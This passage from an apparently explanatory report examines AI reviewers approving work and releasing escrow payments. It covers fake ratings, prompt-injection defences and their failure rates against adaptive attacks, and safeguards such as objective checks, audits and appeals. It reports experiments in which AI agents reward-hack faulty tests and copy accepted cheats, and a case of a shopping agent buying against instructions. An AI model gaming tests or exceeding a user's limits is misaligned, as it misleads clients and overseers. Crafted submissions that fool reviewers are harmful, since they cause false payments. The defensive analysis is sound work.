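A client can learn more from a worker's record when the reviewer is better at separating good work from bad. Suppose the reviewer approves 90 percent of honest work and 50 percent of work crafted to manipulate it. An honest worker is then 1.8 times as likely as a dishonest one to have any given job approved, and about 357 times (1.8^10) as likely to have ten approved in a row. If the reviewer approves 85 percent of crafted work instead, an honest worker is only about 1.8 times as likely to have ten approved in a row.

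The record also has to include failures. If it counts only completed jobs, a dishonest worker with a 50 percent success rate can complete ten jobs in about 20 attempts, while an honest worker needs about 11. Both records would look the same to a client. A worker could also hide failures by opening a new account after a rejection.

A high approval rate can mean little. On MTurk, Xu and Malkin accepted only participants whose past clients had approved more than 98 percent of their work, and still suspected most of them of using AI. Completion rates also revealed little about cheating in the simulated market. When the agents received instructions to cheat, the share of their agreed sales that completed with an unavailable or misdescribed item rose from 15 to 33 percent, but the overall completion rate for deals involving these agents fell only from 86 to 83 percent.

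In October 2026, Sun and colleagues tried to link real public feedback to completed work. They examined the first 10,000 identities registered on Ethereum under the ERC-8004 identity standard and found 980 feedback records about 628 of them. Each record can point to a separate document with more detail. The researchers retrieved 223 of these documents and could read 219, which covered only 12 agents. None of the 219 had a task or job identifier in the fields the researchers searched. Four were explicitly about checks that a service was online, and two contained structured payment references.

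Those two documents could be traced to confirmed payments from the reviewer to the agent's declared wallet, but neither identified what the agent had delivered, and one named the wrong blockchain. Most of the feedback may describe real work, but a client could not confirm that from these documents. The registry does not require such links. In local tests by Sun and colleagues, it accepted one correctly linked record and seven with missing or inconsistent links.

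*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a larger study covering three blockchains until May 2026, supports the same conclusion. It found that 98.7 to 100 percent of feedback, depending on the blockchain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Posting a rating typically cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. Even with scores limited to 100, one extra top rating was enough to bring the median agent's average to 90.

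A single extreme rating can also destroy an honest worker's good reputation. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, but the registry allows extreme values, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring the plain average down to zero. The standard does include a warning against using an unfiltered average, and clients are meant to choose whose ratings they count.

For now, a dishonest worker who wants a good reputation has little need to fool an AI reviewer, because fake ratings are cheaper. That could change if clients start to ignore ratings without proof of payment. A false approval comes with a real job and a real payment, so filters that remove fake ratings would miss it, and it would become more valuable as those filters improve.

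### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Workers increasingly delegate jobs to AI agents, which may learn from each other's successes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure this. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

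Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing which submissions the system had accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The cheating code was a useful example in its own right, so Vaid also varied the label while keeping the code the same. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat. When the record also stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat's author, 68 percent still copied it. Approval therefore encouraged copying, but many agents copied working code even without it.

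For the same reason, catching the cheat didn't stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

Two other results suggest that a marketplace could encourage cheating without showing anyone a successful example. When the instructions stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such statement. In the second result, 14 percent of agents cheated when they could see six failed honest attempts, compared with none when the record was empty. A reviewer that rejects good work may therefore lead other agents to cheat.

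Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 versus 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest, but none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated on it.

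Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Agents in most marketplaces have less opportunity to copy than they did in these experiments. Competing workers normally can't read each other's files, and ERC-8183 publishes only a short reference to the work. The experiments also made cheating unusually attractive because honest code had no chance of acceptance. Copying is more likely where one company runs many agents that share a memory or code repository, or where a marketplace publishes approved work as examples. One false approval could then influence hundreds of later submissions.

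### Stricter review and unpaid honest work

A marketplace that discovers false approvals will probably make its reviewer stricter, and honest workers may lose income as a result. Suppose workers submit 100 pump reports priced at 500 dollars each, of which 70 are good and 30 are bad. The current reviewer approves 90 percent of the good reports and 50 percent of the bad ones. A stricter setting approves 70 percent of the good reports and 20 percent of the bad ones. The number of bad reports that clients pay for falls from 15 to 6, which saves them 4,500 dollars. But the number of good reports refused rises from 7 to 21, so honest workers lose another 7,000 dollars in payments. A client who has already received a refused report may get good work without paying for it.

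A more accurate check avoids that trade-off but doesn't guarantee payment for good work. Sun and colleagues made approval under ERC-8183 depend on an objective check. This stopped all 12 payments for bad work, but only 8 of the 16 good submissions earned payment, no more than before. All 16 earned payment once workers could trigger the check themselves. The researchers built the cases to expose such failures, so the proportions don't measure how often the failures happen in practice.

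Human clients already penalize workers on weak evidence. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), and 44 had noticed AI-generated answers in work they had commissioned online. Of these, 38.6 percent had rejected submissions, the same share had blocked workers, and 15.9 percent had withheld payment. The most common signs they relied on were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that penalizing workers based on unreliable signals is ethically questionable.

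Speed may be an especially poor sign of AI use. In the drone survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Style is also an uncertain sign. Two human raters considered 11 participants legitimate who had admitted using AI or been flagged by the copying-and-pasting rules, and they suspected six others whom these criteria had cleared. If payment had depended on either method alone, some people might have been denied money that they would have received under the other.

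Tighter controls can also make the work worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5 percent still used AI, well below the 83.7 percent they had suspected before. But 29.4 percent of the group gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or an unrelated response.

Some workers never receive a verdict. Mehta and Deshkumar tested RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents hire people, with a small job that asked applicants to follow an Instagram page. One of them followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. A single case doesn't show how common this is, but it shows how a client can get work done before owing anything. Listings had a median of 29 applications, so a client who asks for proof with each application could collect a lot of free work. The workers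 would also struggle to find out who was responsible, because the platform labelled 300 of its 303 listings as coming from a human, including all 99 that came through interfaces meant for software.

Extra checking also delays payment for people whose work passes. If a worker finishes one 500-dollar report a day and waits 19 days for each payment, as can happen on Upwork when the client doesn't respond, the worker is soon owed about 9,500 dollars at any time. That is harder for someone who needs the money for rent than for someone with savings, so a longer review period may drive out good workers who are short of cash.

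### Who bears the loss

Unless someone recovers the money, the payment rules determine who bears the loss. The table shows the result under ERC-8183, assuming that the platform charges a fee and the evaluator's operator earns one as in the reference code.

| What goes wrong | Client | Worker | Platform and reviewer's operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval | Pays for bad work | Keeps the payment | Earn their usual fees |
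| False rejection | Gets a refund | Has worked for nothing | Earn no fee |
| No verdict by the deadline | Can get a refund | Has worked for nothing | Earn no fee |

Unless the operator has put up a bond or accepted liability by contract, it loses at most a fee when the model is wrong, so it has little financial reason to prevent false approvals.

A client who paid for nine invented suppliers could sue the worker for breach of contract. The client would have to show that the report didn't meet the criteria, but not that the worker intended to deceive anyone. The approval may be an obstacle if both sides agreed that the reviewer's verdict would be final, because the worker can then argue that the client accepted the risk of a mistake. English courts generally hold parties to an expert's decision that they agreed to treat as final, unless one of them obtained it by fraud. It is uncertain whether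 the courts would treat a language model's verdict the same way.

Fraud requires dishonesty, which is harder to prove. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine as well as to a person. A worker who lies that "all 48 tests pass" could therefore commit fraud even if only a model reads the claim. It is less clear whether a hidden instruction to approve the work would count, because an instruction isn't a statement of fact. A prosecutor might still argue that by submitting the file, the worker implied they had made an honest attempt at the job. A worker who copied the instruction from a web page without noticing it has not been dishonest, but may still have to correct a bad report or return the money.

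Few clients would sue over 500 dollars, especially if the worker is in another country and known only by a wallet address. The platform's terms will often matter more. They may let the platform freeze a balance, reverse a payment during a holding period or close an account, but may also limit what it owes when its own reviewer makes a mistake. A client who uses a bare escrow contract may have no platform to complain to. If the client picked the evaluator's address from a public list, there may be no agreement with the evaluator's operator either.

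Disputes become more complicated when an AI agent makes the payment. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a valid charge. All three records can be accurate without linking the charge to the limits the user set for that task.

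If a crafted submission makes a paying reviewer send 500 dollars to a stranger, the client could argue that it had authorised payment only to the worker. That argument is much weaker after an ordinary false approval, because the money went to the agreed person after the agreed event. The client would have to challenge the reviewer's verdict instead of the transfer, and payment records alone wouldn't settle that dispute.

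US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the national standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority to an agent. But Fortune points out that the bill would not expressly require evidence tracing a task through every company's systems, from the user's request to the final outcome.

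Workers in the European Union may have stronger rights against a wrong rejection. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers platforms that organise paid work by individuals in the EU and use automated systems to monitor or make decisions about them. It applies regardless of where the platform is based and whether the work is done online or in person. Its rules on automated decisions generally protect self-employed people as well as employees.

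If an automated system makes or contributes to a decision to refuse payment, the platform must give the worker written reasons. The worker can also ask a human contact to explain the decision and can request a review, and the platform must answer that request within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, or make any other decision that harms the worker as much. An AI reviewer could probably still refuse an ordinary payment, as long as the worker receives reasons and can have a person review the refusal.

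The right to a review excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation, mainly those who sell services to consumers through a platform. The directive doesn't protect clients who pay for bad work or AI agents that do the work. It may also be hard to apply to an escrow contract that no company runs.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if an AI reviewer wrongly rejects a freelancer's pump report, the freelancer has to rely on the national law that implements it. If the country missed the deadline, the freelancer may not yet be able to use the new right to a review against the platform, though existing data-protection and contract law may still help.

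## Safeguards and what they cost

Defences meant to stop an AI reviewer from being fooled tend to fail against attackers who adapt. Controls on what happens after the verdict work better, but many of them make honest workers wait or require a person's time.

### Reading what a person would see

An operator can keep out most hidden text by having the model read a picture of each page instead of the text extracted from the file.

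*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) tested 25 ways of making a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible page. Each of the seven commercial AI services in the study let through between 12 and 21 of them. Rendering the pages as images was the strongest defence, but only when the service did it every time. Gemini's web chat, which appeared to read pictures of the pages, resisted all 25 in files of 1, 40 and 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 worked, and the user got no sign that anything had changed. Liu and Ming suspect that the service switches to cheaper text extraction for long files. An operator using someone else's file reader should therefore test it on long files or set a page limit.

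The file reader had more effect than the model on which manipulations got through. Three Anthropic models of very different capability let through the same 15 manipulations, while GPT-5.4 let through 21 when accessed through OpenAI and 17 when accessed through Microsoft's cloud.

Another option is to compare the extracted text with the visible page. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that does this and then searches the hidden text for phrases typical of injections. The tool found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one, and raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers, a rate of about 0.09 percent. At that rate, a marketplace with 10,000 honest submissions a month might have to check nine by hand. But the researchers had collected most of the 113 documents by searching the web for familiar injection phrases, so the perfect score is weak evidence that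 the tool would catch unusual wording. The tool also took 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop.

Liu and Ming's scanner takes less than 0.3 seconds because it inspects only the structure of the file. It reported possible hidden text in 0.11 percent of academic papers, but a suspicious font in 6.81 percent. The researchers checked 30 of the font warnings by hand, and all were harmless. A font warning is therefore a poor reason to refuse payment, though it does justify comparing the two versions of the file.

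These checks don't help with an instruction that anyone can see on the page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that a detector reading only the embedded text may miss words inside an image, and one reading only the image may miss text hidden in the file.

### Separating and detecting instructions

Operators can mark the worker's text so the model can distinguish it from the operators' instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that one such method, spotlighting, cut the success rate of attacks from more than 50 percent to less than 2 percent in a 2024 test. Spotlighting's inventors warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking can imitate it. Changing the marking at random for each submission would make imitation harder and cost almost nothing.

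A stricter approach is to keep most of the worker's words away from the model that decides. Sun and colleagues show that a message can't sway a decision that depends only on a fixed set of facts unaffected by the message's wording. For the pump report, a program could copy each supplier's name, price and link into a form, and the deciding model would see only that form. This would remove the covering note and any claims about the client's wishes. It would not work for the summary, because the client is paying for the wording itself.

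Detectors that look for injected text perform badly on mixed material. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on 47,611 examples of attacks and harmless text: two small classifiers from Meta's Prompt Guard 2 family, GPT-5.5, and Jev, the decision model mentioned earlier.

| Detector | Attacks caught when 1% of harmless text raises an alarm | Attacks missed at the default setting | Harmless text flagged at the default setting | Average time |
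|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.9% | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 s |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 0.04 s |
| Jev | 12.5% | 64.9% | 4.8% | 0.19 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.4% | 17.1% | 13.0% | 3.9 s |

Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 submissions, ten of which contain injections. At these rates, GPT-5.5 at its default setting would catch about eight of the ten and also flag about 129 honest submissions. If the marketplace refused everything flagged, it would do far more harm to honest workers than to attackers.

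Sending only the uncertain cases to a stronger model didn't solve the problem. To miss no more than 1 percent of attacks, Lan and colleagues had to pass more than 91.8 percent of all inputs to GPT-5.5, set to be very strict. The combined system then flagged 41 to 46 percent of the harmless text. About three quarters of the examples came from a single collection, so a detector may do better or worse on real submissions, and an operator would have to test it on those.

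False claims get past elaborate detectors as well as simple filters. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* describes a detector that gives the model a test instruction and raises an alarm if the submission makes the model abandon it. A false claim doesn't make the model abandon the instruction, so it raises no alarm. But false claims don't always work. The same paper cites an experiment in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit had no significant effect on eight code-reviewing models, unlike the false-authority attack described earlier.

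### Training, and attackers who adapt

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in material they are only supposed to read, which has helped considerably. Kurakin and colleagues note that fewer than 1 percent of the attacks collected in a public contest now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But the contestants wrote those attacks against other models, and someone attacking a particular marketplace can revise an injection until it works there.

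Many published defences fail against attacks tailored to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences with attacks tuned to each one. The attacks broke most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The attacks took considerable computing power, more than a 500-dollar job would justify, though perhaps not more than a reusable attack template would.

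Smaller testing budgets also help the attacker, because an operator who tests a defence with a downloaded list of fixed injections is likely to overrate it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), attacks on a small Qwen model were averaged over several defences. The best fixed attack succeeded 21.7 percent of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8 percent. Some defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones in up to half of cases.

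Combining defences helps, but not enough to rely on them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* used an attack that evolves its text over many rounds to change AI judges' verdicts.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None (most vulnerable model) | 73.8% |
| Content moderation | 67.5% |
| Filter for instructions | 63.7% |
| Check for statistically unusual text | 58.4% |
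| All three combined | 42.1% |

The judges in that study are old or small by current standards, so the differences between rows matter more than the absolute rates. A panel of seven varied models did better, at 19.3 percent. Attacks were much more effective when placed in the model's system instructions, as were the claims of expertise described earlier.

One experiment suggests that checks in ordinary code are a sturdier defence than the model itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A code check that inspected each answer before it reached the user let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. It worked because the code could compare each answer with the secret. A payment program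 can likewise store the correct recipient and price and compare each payment with them. But a program can detect an undeserved "pass" only if it can check the work itself.

### Letting a program decide

Sun and colleagues tested how much such a check improves the ERC-8183 escrow. Each job was to compute the hash of one of four Ethereum documents, a result anyone can check by recomputing it. For each document, the researchers staged seven cases before the deadline. In four, the worker's submission was correct, and the evaluator approved it, approved it twice, rejected it or stayed silent. The other three involved a wrong hash, the wrong input and a replaced submission. Across the four documents, this gave 16 conforming and 12 nonconforming submissions. Another 12 cases tested what happened after the deadline.

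| Who can accept the work | Nonconforming work paid (of 12) | Conforming work paid (of 16) | Late cases paid (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, whose word is final | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| A fixed check that only the evaluator can run | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| The same check, which the worker can also run | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The researchers scripted the approvals of bad work, so the first row shows that the escrow did nothing to stop them, not that evaluators approve all bad work. The fixed check recomputed the hash and rejected every wrong one. It didn't help good workers until they could run it themselves, because an evaluator who stays silent never runs it.

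The improvement costs money. An ordinary approval used 81,523 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation, for which users pay a fee. The check used 247,870 to 1,702,640 units, roughly 3 to 21 times as much, and longer documents used more. A worker who triggers the check normally pays that fee.

In a second test, eight AI models did similar jobs and computed all 64 hashes correctly. Sun and colleagues then replaced the hash in each submission with a wrong one. The escrow paid for all 64 when an evaluator approved them, whereas the check that workers could run blocked payment for every one. When the evaluator did not respond, that check released payment for all 64 original, correct answers. A strict parser would have left nine of those unpaid because the models hadn't followed the required answer format.

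In a separate simulation, the worker could call the check only after silence or an explicit rejection. Five of 11 good submissions still ended without a usable acceptance because the evaluator had issued an invalid or outdated approval. A worker should therefore be able to run the check after any failed acceptance, and early enough to get paid before someone triggers the refund.

### Work that needs judgement

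Anyone can safely be allowed to run a hash check as often as they like, because it always gives the right answer. This isn't true of an AI reviewer judging subjective work. Workers who could call the reviewer at will would have more chances to find a version it accepts. Keeping the model, prompt and sampling settings constant might make the verdict repeatable, but an auditor who reran the review would then reproduce any wrong verdict.

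Operators can still reduce the part of a review that needs judgement. The client for the pump report could pay 400 dollars for the table of suppliers and 100 dollars for the written summary. A program would check that the twenty companies are distinct and appear in official registers, that every link opens, and that each page contains the exact price and a sentence the worker quoted from it. Most or all of the nine invented suppliers would fail the register check. The model would then answer only narrow questions about the table, such as whether the quoted sentence refers to the right pump. A worker who fooled the model about the summary would gain 100 dollars instead of 500.

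Someone has to write these checks, and badly written ones can reject honest work or accept false evidence. An entry for a supplier that doesn't publish prices would fail unless the check accepts "price on request". A dishonest worker could put up a web page with an invented price, so the program should accept only the supplier's own site or another source the client has named in advance.

For software, the client can keep some of the tests secret until the worker has delivered. The worker who stored the answers to ten sample addresses would then fail on the other addresses in the secret tests. The client can publish a hash of these tests beforehand to prove later that it didn't change them. An honest worker still takes a risk, because they can't check in advance whether the secret tests are fair.

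### Keeping the model away from the money

An operator can limit an AI reviewer to approving work by removing its payment tool and having a separate program pay the agreed sum. Goenka and colleagues build TessPay around this separation, and its AI agents can reach the money only through a small set of permitted functions. Mao and colleagues also recommend separating an agent's reasoning from custody of the funds, and checking every proposed action against a written policy. They rate the policy check as the most robust single defence of an agent's integrity, although it adds delay.

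For an escrow with a fixed price, this is an easy way to prevent redirected or inflated payments, provided the model also can't edit the policy, the list of recipients or the spending limit. It is less flexible, since a bonus for fast work would need a new agreement signed by the client. It also does nothing to prevent false approvals.

A cap on automatic payments limits the damage from false approvals by requiring a person to approve any payment above it. ZenML's *AI-Powered Escrow Agent for Programmable Money Settlement* (2025) describes other controls for Circle's prototype, including several signatures for large payments, lists of permitted and blocked recipients, and a way to pause the contract. Mao and colleagues warn that extra signatures add less protection when they come from agents built on the same model.

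A cap on the payment per job also encourages attackers to take many small jobs. At 50 dollars each, an attacker whose template passes 20 percent of the time would earn 10,000 dollars from 1,000 jobs. If each worker could receive at most 500 dollars a week automatically, the attacker would need 20 accounts to collect that in one week. That may be easy where accounts are cheap, so the marketplace also needs a limit on total automatic payments across all accounts and an alarm for sudden changes in the approval rate.

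### Fewer attempts

Limiting retries does little harm to honest workers. In the earlier example, a crafted submission with a 5 percent chance of passing per attempt would pass within three attempts 14 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent within 20. A good submission with a 90 percent chance per attempt would pass within three attempts 99.9 percent of the time. These figures assume independent attempts, but a reviewer that wrongly rejects a good submission once may well do so again, so workers who use up their attempts should be able to reach a person.

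The marketplace should also return the old verdict when someone resubmits an unchanged file, and count attempts across related accounts where it can. It can tell workers which requirement they missed, such as a source for row 12, without revealing scores that would help an attacker tune the text. Workers can still practise on a similar model elsewhere.

### Holding periods and audits

A holding period, sometimes called a challenge period, delays payment so that someone can object. It works only if somebody checks the work before the period ends. Under ERC-8183, it must also end before the job's deadline, or anyone could trigger a refund while an honest worker was waiting to be paid.

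Random audits provide that second look when clients don't. Take the previous section's 100 pump reports, priced at 500 dollars each. The AI reviewer approves 63 of the 70 good reports and 15 of the 30 bad ones. Suppose clients spot and report 20 percent of the bad reports within three days and 60 percent within 14. An auditor charges 40 dollars per report, recognises 90 percent of the bad ones, and finishes before the hold ends. If a is the share of approved reports audited and c the share of bad ones that clients catch, and the two are independent, the expected loss is

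15 × 500 × (1 − c) × (1 − 0.9a) dollars.

| Holding period | Reports audited | Paid for bad reports | Cost of audits | Chance that a bad submission gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $7,500 | $0 | 50% |
| 3 days | None | $6,000 | $0 | 40% |
| 3 days | 20% | $4,920 | $624 | 33% |
| 14 days | None | $3,000 | $0 | 20% |
| 14 days | 20% | $2,460 | $624 | 16% |

With a three-day hold, the audits save 1,080 dollars and cost 624. With a 14-day hold, they save only 540 dollars because clients have already caught most of the bad reports. But if clients never open the files, the loss stays at 7,500 dollars with a 14-day hold alone, and adding the audits would reduce it to 6,150.

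The last column matters because it affects what workers choose to do. An honest report costs 270 dollars to produce and has a 90 percent chance of approval. A fake costs 2 dollars and earns more on average if its chance of payment is above about 36 percent. A three-day hold leaves that chance at 40 percent, and auditing a fifth of the approved reports lowers it to 33 percent. The 14-day hold lowers it further without audits, but an honest worker who finishes one report a day would be owed about 7,000 dollars at any time, compared with 1,500 dollars under the three-day hold.

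At least part of the audit sample should be random. If auditors looked only at large jobs or new accounts, attackers would learn to use small jobs and old accounts. An audit after payment can still uncover a reused template or lead to an account being closed, although it probably won't recover the money.

Audits also show the operator how often the reviewer is wrong, but a reliable estimate takes many of them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* gives a cautious rule for the number of independent checks. To be within e of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − d, the operator needs

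n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²).

To estimate the share of wrong approvals to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, a marketplace needs to audit 738 randomly chosen approvals. That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true share is. The normal approximation gives about 240 if roughly a fifth of approvals are wrong. At 40 dollars each, 240 audits cost 9,600 dollars, which is harder for a small marketplace to absorb because it has fewer jobs to spread the cost over.

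### Appeals and staked juries

An appeal lets a worker challenge a wrong rejection, or a client challenge a wrong approval while the money is still in escrow. Some platform workers already have a legal right to human review. Where that right doesn't apply, the parties can agree in advance to use a service such as Kleros, whose jurors put up a stake. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a reward, and those who don't can lose part of their stake. The losing side can pay to appeal to a larger jury.

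The appeal fee keeps out some weak cases. Suppose a jury of three costs a nonrefundable 90 dollars. A worker with a rejected 500-dollar report gains on average from appealing if the chance of winning is above 18 percent. An honest worker will usually have better odds than that, and one who invented nine suppliers should have worse. Nobody would pay 90 dollars to appeal the rejection of a ten-dollar image, however unfair the verdict. Refunding the fee to winners would help honest workers with small jobs, as long as they can afford to pay it first.

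Juries have weaknesses too. Sun and colleagues note that they depend on enough people taking part and on no group controlling too much of the stake. The rewards also encourage jurors to vote as they expect others to, even when a careful reading of the report might lead to a different vote. Jurors can also save time by pasting the submission into a chatbot, and a submission crafted to mislead a model could then do so again. Giving jurors the rendered pages and the results of the objective checks would reduce that risk but not remove it.

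An ERC-8183 job needs a way to appeal built in from the start, because neither side can appeal after the contract has paid or refunded the money. The client could name a separate contract as the evaluator, which would receive the AI's verdict, wait for objections and call a jury if anyone objects. A bond can be added to discourage bribery, but like the other safeguards, it covers only part of the problem.

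| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading rendered pages | Text hidden from human readers | Visible instructions, words in images, false claims | The operator, for each page |
| Marking the worker's text | Simple injected commands | Imitated markings, false claims | The operator, very little |
| Injection detectors | Some familiar injections | Reworded injections, false claims | The operator, and honest workers who get flagged |
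| Models trained to resist | Most known injections | Persistent attackers, ordinary mistakes | The operator, if resistant models cost more |
| Objective checks | Any result that breaks the rule, however persuasive | Qualities the rule doesn't cover | The client writes the rule; whoever runs it pays the fee |
| No payment authority for the model | Redirected or inflated payments | False approvals of the agreed worker | The operator, mostly once |
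| Caps on automatic payment | Large single losses | Many small losses | Clients and workers on large jobs, who wait for a person |
| Limited retries | Repeated guessing | Practice elsewhere, new accounts | Honest workers who need more corrections |
| Holding periods | Bad work that someone notices in time | Files nobody opens, defects that appear later | Honest workers, who wait for their money |
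| Random audits | Bad work in the sample, reused templates | Most bad work outside the sample | The marketplace, and its users through fees |
| Appeals and staked juries | Wrong rejections, and wrong approvals caught before payment | Small disputes, errors the jurors share | The side that appeals, or the side that loses |
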